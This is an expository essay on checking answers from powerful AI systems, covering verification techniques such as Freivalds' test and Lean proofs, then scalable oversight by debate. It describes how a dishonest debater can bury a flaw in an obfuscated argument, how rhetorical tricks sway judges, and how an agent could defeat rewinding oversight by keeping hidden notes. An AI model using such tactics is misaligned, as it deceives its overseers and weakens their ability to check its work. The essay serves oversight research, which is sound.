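The best lead was a story that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and had the solution in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, with the computer's clock as its starting value.

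A person can check Claude's answer without knowing how Claude found it. The checker starts the generator at 871696354, which is how a computer clock records 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and splits its output into 20-byte blocks. The 1,842nd block is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The start time acts as a certificate, meaning extra material supplied with an answer that lets a checker confirm it with little effort. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that his own version of the procedure reproduced the seeds of the standard's five best-known curves.

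Coincidence can't explain the match. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 blocks for each second gives about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates. There are roughly 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance that any candidate would match a given seed by luck is less than one in 10³⁶.

The check establishes only where the seeds came from. About twice as many seeds from the generator meet the known criteria as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why it skipped the others. In principle, someone could have chosen which ones to publish. But Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options. The technique that critics had proposed for planting a weakness relied on about 2⁷⁰.

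### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

The seeds were easy to confirm because checking them meant redoing a short calculation. In other cases, a checker can confirm a calculation with much less work than redoing it would take. The classic example is a test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

Suppose a machine multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns a third, *C*. The usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications. To test whether *C* = *AB*, the checker picks a random vector *r*, a column of *n* entries that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A* to get *A*(*Br*), and compares that with *Cr*. Each of these three products takes only about *n*² multiplications. If *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ, *C* is wrong.

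If they agree, *C* could still be wrong. Let *D* = *AB* − *C* be the table of errors, and suppose some row has a non-zero entry in column *j*. The check misses the error in that row only if the row's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of *r*, add up to zero. Once every other entry of *r* is chosen, setting *r*ⱼ to 1 instead of 0 changes this sum by a non-zero amount, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

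A small example reaches the limit. If *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the machine returns 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (0, 0) or (1, 0), the test multiplies the wrong entry by zero and the answer passes. If *r* is (0, 1) or (1, 1), the second entries of the two results differ by one, so the test detects the error and shows that it is in the second row.

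Each repeat of the test with new random vectors at least halves the chance that a wrong product passes, so the chance of it passing 20 rounds is at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For tables with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, while the usual method takes a trillion multiplications.

Faster ways of multiplying exist, but Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that even the best possible one needs a number of steps that grows as about *n* to the power 9/4. For large enough tables, checking a matrix product therefore provably takes fewer steps than producing one. Many researchers used to expect that the best possible method would take barely more than *n*² steps, which would have left almost no gap between the two.

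The guarantee also holds however the machine arrived at *C*, even if its developers trained it to pass this test. The checker draws its vector after seeing the answer, so training has no fixed blind spot to exploit, as it would with a human judge. The test cannot establish that *A* and *B* were the right tables to multiply. It only checks *C* against a specification, the exact statement of what an answer must satisfy, which here is *C* = *AB*.

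### Program checkers and self-correction

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the idea in 1989. Their program checker tests a program's answer to the user's question without looking inside the program, sometimes by asking it other questions. The checker must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if the answer to this question is wrong. If this answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject. Users therefore never have to establish that the whole program is correct.

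One of their checkers tests a program's output that two networks, *G* and *H*, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker tosses a coin to pick *G* or *H*, shuffles the labels, and has the program determine whether the result matches *G*. If the networks are different, a correct program answers yes exactly when the coin picked *G*. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't show which one was picked, so the program's answer is wrong half the time. After twenty rounds, a false output again has less than one chance in a million of passing.

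Sometimes a checker can also repair the answer. In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get right answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs, without finding out which ones. Their simplest case is a linear function, one for which *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). The numbers here wrap round at some limit, as hours do on a clock, so adding *x* to a random number gives another equally random number.

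Suppose the program is wrong on a fraction *e* of inputs. To find *f*(*x*), draw a random *r*, ask the program for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and subtract:

*f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*)

Taken separately, *x* + *r* and *r* are both completely random inputs, so each of the program's two answers is wrong with probability *e*. The difference is therefore wrong with probability at most 2*e*, even if the program always fails on *x* itself. For instance, let *f*(*x*) = 7*x*, with numbers wrapping around to 0 at 101, and suppose the program gives 71 for *f*(10) when the right answer is 70. With *r* = 58, it gives 72 for *f*(68) and 2 for *f*(58), and the difference is 70.

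A majority vote over several random values of *r* reduces the error further. If the program fails on 5 per cent of inputs, a single subtraction is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time, and the majority of 11 is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. The method requires *e* to be below a quarter, so that each vote is more likely right than wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also gave a test for this condition, which draws random *x* and *y* and checks whether the program's answers for them add up to its answer for *x* + *y*. A program that nearly always passes must agree with some linear function on most inputs, but the user still has to confirm that this function is the intended one.

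Asking a language model the same question 11 times and taking the most common answer resembles self-correction but is much weaker. It removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but if the model is consistently wrong about this patient's tumour, the most common answer will be wrong too. Self-correction works because it replaces the hard question with random ones that the program mostly gets right. Treatment plans don't have the structure this requires, since nobody can work out the right treatment for one patient by subtracting the treatments of two others.

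### What interactive proofs add

A certificate is fixed in advance, like a written proof. In an interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, a weak verifier asks a powerful but untrusted prover questions, some chosen at random. The verifier should almost always accept a true claim from an honest prover, and almost never accept a false one, whatever the prover does. The network checker already works this way.

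Interaction helps far more than researchers expected. In 1990 they showed that it lets a verifier check the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. For example, a verifier can become convinced that White can force a win from a given position in a suitably generalised form of chess without knowing how to play the winning moves.

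The central technique turns the claim into one about polynomials. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial in 20 variables sums to *K* over all 1,048,576 ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The verifier asks for the same sum with the first variable left open, which is a short polynomial *s*(*X*), and checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *K*. It then draws a random number *r* and asks the prover to justify the value *s*(*r*), a claim that involves only 19 variables.

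If *K* was false, the prover can pass the first step only by sending a false *s*. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so at a random *r* the prover almost certainly has another false claim to defend. After 20 rounds no variables remain, and the verifier does the last small calculation itself. If each *r* comes from a range of about a billion numbers, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most about 60 in a billion.

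An audience member at Leike's 2023 talk compared the prover in an interactive proof to Pinocchio, forced to tell bigger and bigger lies. But he could not think of a useful counterpart for AI oversight, because the method depends on rewriting the question as polynomials. Debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, is related to interactive proofs but is meant to work without this step.

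### Bringing these guarantees to AI advice

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) discusses two ways of applying the theory to language models. One is the self-proving model of Amit and colleagues, which is trained to prove each of its answers to a fixed verifier. Suppose a model says that the largest number dividing both 212 and 159 is 53, and adds that 53 = 212 − 159. The verifier confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 53, so no larger number can divide both. The verifier protects against wrong answers from any prover, including a badly trained model. Experiments are needed to find how often the model can prove its right answers, but when it fails to prove one, the user is left without an answer and is not misled.

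Zhang and colleagues have a person act as the verifier. The reviewer questions a model about one fixed claim, and each check the claim passes counts as evidence for it. The reviewer accepts the claim once there is enough evidence, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out. If the application can supply upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person makes a mistake in a check, the procedure keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level, even if the model adapts its replies to the questions.

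Their example is a conference schedule that a model has declared free of conflicts. The organiser picks one of its requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has 200 requirements and breaks one of them, each random check has a 1/200 chance of finding the conflict. It would take about 600 checks to reduce the chance of missing it below 5 per cent, three times as many as checking every requirement once. If the schedule breaks 20 requirements, 29 checks are enough. Freivalds' test needs far fewer checks because a single wrong entry in the table affects half of all possible vectors. Most arguments in ordinary language are more like the schedule, since they can contain one false premise among many true ones.

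More checking also makes true claims more likely to be rejected. Suppose the model answers a fair question adequately 99 per cent of the time, and the reviewer checks correctly 98 per cent of the time. The theory then guarantees that a true claim passes five rounds 86 per cent of the time, but 20 rounds only 55 per cent. Several small checks can still be better than one big one. Using assumed figures for mental effort, Zhang and colleagues show that a person could meet the targets with five rounds of a randomised test on a matrix product, but not by doing the multiplication directly.

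They have not tested any of this on people. In simulations on hard science and general-knowledge questions, a second language model played the reviewer. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. This is not very surprising, because the theory depends on how likely a follow-up question is to expose a wrong answer. Nobody knows that probability for a subject like chemistry, and it can't be derived from the theory. The theory also covers only statements that are definitely true or false.

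### Lean and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Mathematics can meet these conditions unusually well. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its small core applies fixed rules of logic to every step, so the result doesn't depend on whether a professor, a student or an AI system found the proof.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it.

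The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃. Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 1 changes the value by 0.2, but only when bit 2 is 1, so its influence is 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial stays between 0 and 1 and its value varies appreciably, at least one bit has a fairly large influence. The conjectured minimum for that influence depends on the polynomial's degree but not on the number of bits.

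This matters for quantum computers because, after one has read its input *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can simulate it by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, until the probability hardly varies with the unread bits. So on yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot need exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

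Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof when he announced it in his blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He says he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. These assurances are separate, since a machine-checked proof raises the questions of whether the formal statement is true, whether it matches what people meant, and whether anyone understands why it holds.

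Lean checks whether a mathematical proof is correct. Its core could contain a bug, or the proof could rest on an extra assumption, but people can test the core and list the assumptions, and the remaining risk is small compared with the risk of error in human review.

People have to check that a formal statement means what was intended. Suppose someone had formalised the conjecture for polynomials whose variance, the usual measure of how much a quantity varies, is above 1/4. No quantity that stays between 0 and 1 can vary that much, so no such polynomials exist. Any statement about all of them would be true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. To rule out this kind of error, someone has to read the statement and its definitions. These are usually far shorter than the proof, and in this case specialists had been working with them for years.

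Software rarely has such well-studied specifications. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that formal proof would be hard to justify for real programs because they are so complicated to specify and change so often. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but somebody still has to know what the program is for. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) argues that much of this knowledge is in neither the code nor its tests, such as which team owns a piece of data and what unit it uses. In the programming experiment, the billing code that ignored refunds passed its automatic check because the check did not test refunds. The code would also have passed a formal proof against the same incomplete specification.

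A correct statement can become bad advice when people draw the wrong conclusion from it. After PSI's announcement, Aaronson notes, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. It doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Shor's method for factoring numbers, because Shor's method relies on a hidden pattern in the data.

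### Whether anyone understands the proof

People who understand a proof can tell which conclusions follow from it, so they can catch mistakes like this more easily. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly because it could no longer assume that authors understood their proofs. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to produce papers on major open questions while knowing little about the question, its field or why it matters. The committee worried that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. It also worried about the number of submissions, which was about 800 for each of the previous two conferences. The public list for 2027 has 1,665.

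Each author may now submit at most five papers, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors must also send a 20-to-30-minute video in which one of them explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk, and it should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

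The video is a weaker check than Lean's, since an author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI system, and reviewers do not have to watch the video. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. But the rule does treat understanding and correctness as separate things to test. For Aaronson's conjecture, the understanding came from four researchers who had proved a special case in August. They read PSI's proof and wrote an exposition for other specialists.

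### Advice without an adequate specification

The tamoxifen plan has no specification that a checker could use. The oncologist wants the treatment that will give this patient the best life she can have, but no test determines whether a plan will do that. Most advice on policy and strategy has the same problem. When economic policy came up in Leike's talk, he said he didn't know whether anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good.

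People can still check parts of such advice. A pharmacist can check the doses and drug interactions in the treatment plan, and a laboratory can confirm that the gene readings belong to this patient. Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to charge drivers for entering the centre, and it recommends £8 a day. Officials can confirm that the law allows the charge, that the system cites real studies and reports their findings accurately, and that the revenue figures add up. They can reword the question or reorder the options to see whether the recommendation changes when it shouldn't. They can also ask for predictions they can check soon, such as the traffic on a particular bridge after three months.

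These checks don't test the assumption that drivers will respond in the same way for ten years. They also can't determine how much cleaner air is worth to people who have to drive to work, which is partly a decision about the city's priorities.

A failed check is a good reason to reject the advice or send it back. A pass is only weak evidence that the advice is good if the checks would miss most bad plans, as they would if bad plans usually fail because of long-term assumptions. Freivalds could prove how often his test catches an error, but the city could only estimate how often its checks catch a bad plan, by trying them on plans it already knew to be bad.

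The city can also make a narrower request, such as the cheapest bus timetable that uses 40 drivers and serves every stop at least every 15 minutes between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. A clerk could check that a timetable meets those requirements, and an optimisation program might supply a certificate that no cheaper one does. But a hospital cleaner whose shift starts at 6 a.m. would have no bus, because the specification left out journeys before 7 a.m.

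## Having two machines argue before a weaker judge

Recognising a flaw often takes less knowledge than finding one. The clerk who approved the bus timetable, for example, would probably have seen the problem if somebody had mentioned the hospital cleaner. An overseer might therefore use a second machine that has an incentive to look for flaws. In a debate, models argue opposing sides, or one criticises the other's answer, before a weaker judge. Theorists have proved that a weak judge could in principle settle very hard questions this way. Experiments with actual judges have given mixed results, partly because they tested different things.

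### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through a debate game. Two models see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training makes the winning behavior more likely. After training, users can ask for an answer without running a debate.

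Suppose the oncologist judges a debate about the tamoxifen plan. One model recommends the plan, and the other objects that the patient takes paroxetine, which interferes with tamoxifen. The first replies that her doctor switched her to a different antidepressant in March and cites the entry in her records, which the oncologist can check in a few seconds. A judge who stopped reading after the objection would have rejected a sound plan, so the debate should continue until neither model can add anything that would change the judge's mind.

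Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy for both models, and they can give the same answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it is true for a given subject and judge.

The full case for a treatment plan would include every possible objection, every reply to each objection, and so on, which is far too much to read. A debate follows only one line of objections and replies. If both models always choose their strongest move, that line is evidence about the rest, much as a beginner can learn which of two Go players is stronger by watching one game and counting the score. This works only if a model loses when it abandons its line of argument and wins when it refutes a single point. Human judges may find the second rule unnatural, since people tend to keep believing a speaker who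 made one bad point and one moving one.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. This is close to how people use AI advisers now. In early experiments, they told the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues report that judges in these experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. When the consultants were people, many of the errors arose because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence.

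### What a weak judge could settle in theory

Suppose that the judge is a fast program *H*. If a model supplies supporting material *x* with its answer to a question *q*, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent can make one reply *y*, the judge can also settle questions of the form

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

which means that some opening argument *x* convinces the judge whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, a class called PSPACE.

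Interactive proofs can solve the same class of problems, but only by rewriting each problem as polynomials. Debate doesn't need this step, so the result still holds when parts of the calculation involve asking a person for a judgement. However, the proof assumes that both models have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge recognised 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, but sided with the honest program 88.9 per cent of the time when the programs chose the six pixels. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because choosing between two named digits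 is easier than choosing among ten. When the judge could name any digit, and any wrong answer counted as a win for the dishonest program, the honest program won 74.4 per cent of the time. That is still a clear gain over 59.4 per cent, though neither program could lie about a pixel.

### Narrowing 1,000 steps to one

The theory also shows how a judge could settle a dispute about a calculation too long for the judge to check. Suppose a model predicts a tumour's size 1,000 days from now by using a fixed rule to calculate each day's size from the previous day's, and its final figure is wrong. The judge can check one day's calculation but not all 1,000.

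When the opponent disputes the final figure, the first model has to state the size on day 500. If that figure is wrong, the first half of the calculation contains an error. If it is right, the error is in the second half, which starts from a true figure and ends at a false one. The opponent picks the faulty half, the first model states a figure for its midpoint, and the process repeats. Whatever figures the first model gives, the disputed stretch always begins with a figure both models accept and ends with one the opponent rejects as false.

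If the only bad step is the 637th, the dispute narrows as follows.

| Halvings | Disputed steps | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 501–1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 501–750 | 250 |
| 3 | 626–750 | 125 |
| 4 | 626–687 | 62 |
| 5 | 626–656 | 31 |
| 6 | 626–641 | 16 |
| 7 | 634–641 | 8 |
| 8 | 634–637 | 4 |
| 9 | 636–637 | 2 |
| 10 | 637 | 1 |

The judge then does one day's calculation and sees that the first model got it wrong. If the first model had been right, the opponent would have ended up disputing a correct step and lost. A calculation with a million steps would take only 20 halvings.

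This version works only when each step has one definite result. If chance plays a part, two honest models could reach different figures. The opponent must also identify the wrong half every time, so here it must be able to do the whole calculation itself.

### When neither side can find the bad step

In 2020 Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit that last requirement by making an argument in which neither side can find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain this obfuscated-arguments problem using prime numbers. A quick test shows that the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time.

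A dishonest debater claims that the product is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run the quick test, so both know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The opponent has to guess a range, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. The opponent will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will rule for the dishonest debater.

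Letting the opponent win by insisting that there is a mistake somewhere would not help. The opponent could then defeat any long argument, including a correct one, and the judge could not tell a correct argument from a flawed one. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning them.

With prime numbers, the judge could avoid the problem by running the quick test. No similar test exists for the advice against chemotherapy, which a model could defend with thousands of small claims about how much each gene reading changes the risk. If one of those claims were wrong, a capable opponent might have good reason to doubt the conclusion but be unable to find the mistake.

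### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to avoid the problem, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is for the first model to write out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, instead of dividing the argument into parts. The opponent points to a step it disputes, and the judge rules on that step alone. The honest side can win with a moderate amount of computing, even against a dishonest model with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. But writing out every step takes a lot of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that for a large piece of software, it would mean documenting how and why every part works.

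*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a version of the method that can also handle steps on which people's judgements vary. The first model states the probability of each possible result of a step, and if the opponent challenges it, the judge estimates the probability by collecting many independent judgements. The guarantee holds only if small errors in these probabilities cannot change the final answer much. A constant *K* measures how sensitive the answer is to these errors, and the number of judgements the judge needs grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the paper's formula gives about 20 million judgements for a single dispute. A practical version would presumably need far fewer than the proof does, but the number could still be large even though it is fixed.

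### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the division into parts but give the opponent an easier job. One model, the prover, splits its claim into several smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until a person can judge what remains. In each round, the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it was right about the direction, and loses if it was wrong.

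Suppose the prover splits a false argument into four claims, one of them false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 75 per cent chance of being true. If the prover says that this is too low for one of them, it gains 0.25 in the three cases out of four where the claim is true and loses 0.75 in the fourth. Its average gain is

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

The prover does no better by saying that the estimate is too high, so it gains nothing by hiding the flaw even from itself.

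Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from gaining much, even without finding the flaw in the prover's argument. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's if the prover splits each claim into only a few smaller ones, but each additional claim in a split multiplies the computation needed by at least eight.

The guarantee applies to an honest prover only if it can answer every smaller claim it makes and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless, at least half of the original total still support the drug, so the argument is fairly stable. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right is much less stable, because a one-in-a-thousand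 doubt about each step could add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. The method rejects some correct arguments of this kind because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

The first published version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and became authors on the corrected July 2026 version.

### Rewinding a single machine

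These guarantees all depend on one of the two machines arguing for the right answer. If both are copies of the same model and share a mistaken belief about tamoxifen, neither will challenge it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes this requirement by having a single machine prove its answer to the judge. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) made oversight more efficient by letting the overseer restore the machine to an earlier state, which can't be done with a person.

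Their method applies to conclusions that would survive some errors in the judgements behind them. Suppose an AI system reads 100,000 letters from residents about the city's proposed road charge and reports that most are in favour, when in fact 55 per cent are against. To support the false report, the system must have misread more than 5 per cent of the letters. If an official reads 90 letters at random, the chance that the system read all of them correctly is less than

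0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

This works only if the system has committed to one full list of readings. Otherwise it could read each letter correctly when asked and still report a false total. The official therefore saves the system's state after it produces the list, asks about one letter, restores the saved state and asks about another. Restoring the state removes any record of earlier questions, so the system can't adjust its answers to fit them. A separate check, based on interactive proofs, confirms that the total follows from the list.

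Guan and colleagues tested the method on calculations that used up to 67 million judgements from an image classifier. The checker typically needed about 76 of those judgements, and checking the largest calculations took 12 per cent of the time needed to redo them. The machine supplying the proof took about 60 times as long as the calculation. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion, without assuming that any machine was honest.

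The guarantee fails if the machine can keep notes somewhere the overseer does not restore, which an AI agent with access to files or the internet might well do. The overseer also has to write out the calculation exactly. Finally, the conclusion must hold even if a certain share of the judgements are wrong, which would rule out a treatment plan that becomes harmful because of one overlooked drug.

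### Hidden and visible evidence

Experiments test whether real models and judges come close to these ideal conditions. In several of the early successes, the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate between people beat consultancy in this setting, and Khan and colleagues found the same for debate between language models in 2024. When Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters in another 2024 study, debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer alone.

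*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that when the story was hidden from the judge, some of the gains came from debaters finding the right passage. That would help an oncologist with 3,000 pages of records to search, but it matters less when the evidence is already visible and the difficulty is working out what follows from it.

Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, another copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In their version of consultancy, the strong model also defended its own solution, so it never had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

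Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by accepting everything. In those three pairings, most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

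In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of its correct verdicts. Without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of them. With one, it had done so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and mostly summarised the two sides' arguments. This resembles automation bias, with the judge relying on the critic as people rely on a machine.

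Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain in one pairing fell from 14 points to 7.

Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement did as well as those who read the full debate, so the exchange of arguments that gives debate its theoretical power contributed nothing to the gain. These problems may not have needed an exchange, since a critic can refute a program with one input on which it fails.

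### Human and model judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people's existing beliefs might keep them from changing their minds when they should in a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people in five conditions. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

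Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate. In the consultancy condition, where one copy argued for an answer and participants could question it, accuracy was effectively unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. Participants who had read a debate were also fairly good at knowing when they were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 per cent had chosen correctly, compared with 61 per cent of the combined sample. Confidence was a much poorer guide to accuracy for the programmers who missed silent defects.

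These results are weaker than they first appear. The debate group started below 50 per cent, so guessing at random would also have raised its score on average. After the debate, more than four in ten of its members still chose the false statement. The percentages suggest that only about 92 people judged in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

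When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and combined their votes, weighting each by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Having participants discuss the debate before giving a final answer produced no further gain.

Debate had no consistent effect on the accuracy of model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this could be chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues also instructed Sonnet to start from a false belief about the topic. It chose correctly in 13 per cent of cases before the debate and 8 per cent after. This may only show that Sonnet followed its instructions, since a belief assigned to a model is not the same as one a person has held for years.

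When three copies of Sonnet discussed a debate, a copy that was right but outnumbered gave up its answer 26 per cent of the time, while one that was wrong and outnumbered corrected itself only 18 per cent of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone could change people's verdicts. They had models write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. A rewritten speech might be longer, use more jargon, contain a logical fallacy, or keep returning to the first facts the reader had learned. The 369 participants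 each judged one debate.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was individually statistically significant. Only 30 per cent of participants could identify which side had used such a technique, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side.

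Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so a typical piece of rhetoric would probably have less effect. They also rewrote only one side at a time, whereas in training both models would learn these techniques and the effects might partly cancel out. Still, verdicts moved on average towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect, which means that judges who respond to these techniques are rewarding something other than the truth.

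Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier to solve. Overall, participants were right only about half the time. Those who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Asking judges to look for evidence they can check might therefore help, but nobody has tested this.

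Both studies recruited only members of the public, online. An oncologist would be a better judge of a debate about chemotherapy, but we don't know how much better, and machines also influenced the experts in the mammogram and heart-sound experiments.

### Training models by debate

Most of these experiments measured whether a single debate helps a judge, using models that had not been trained to argue before that judge. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way of training models. A judge's weaknesses matter more in training because the models have thousands of chances to find them.

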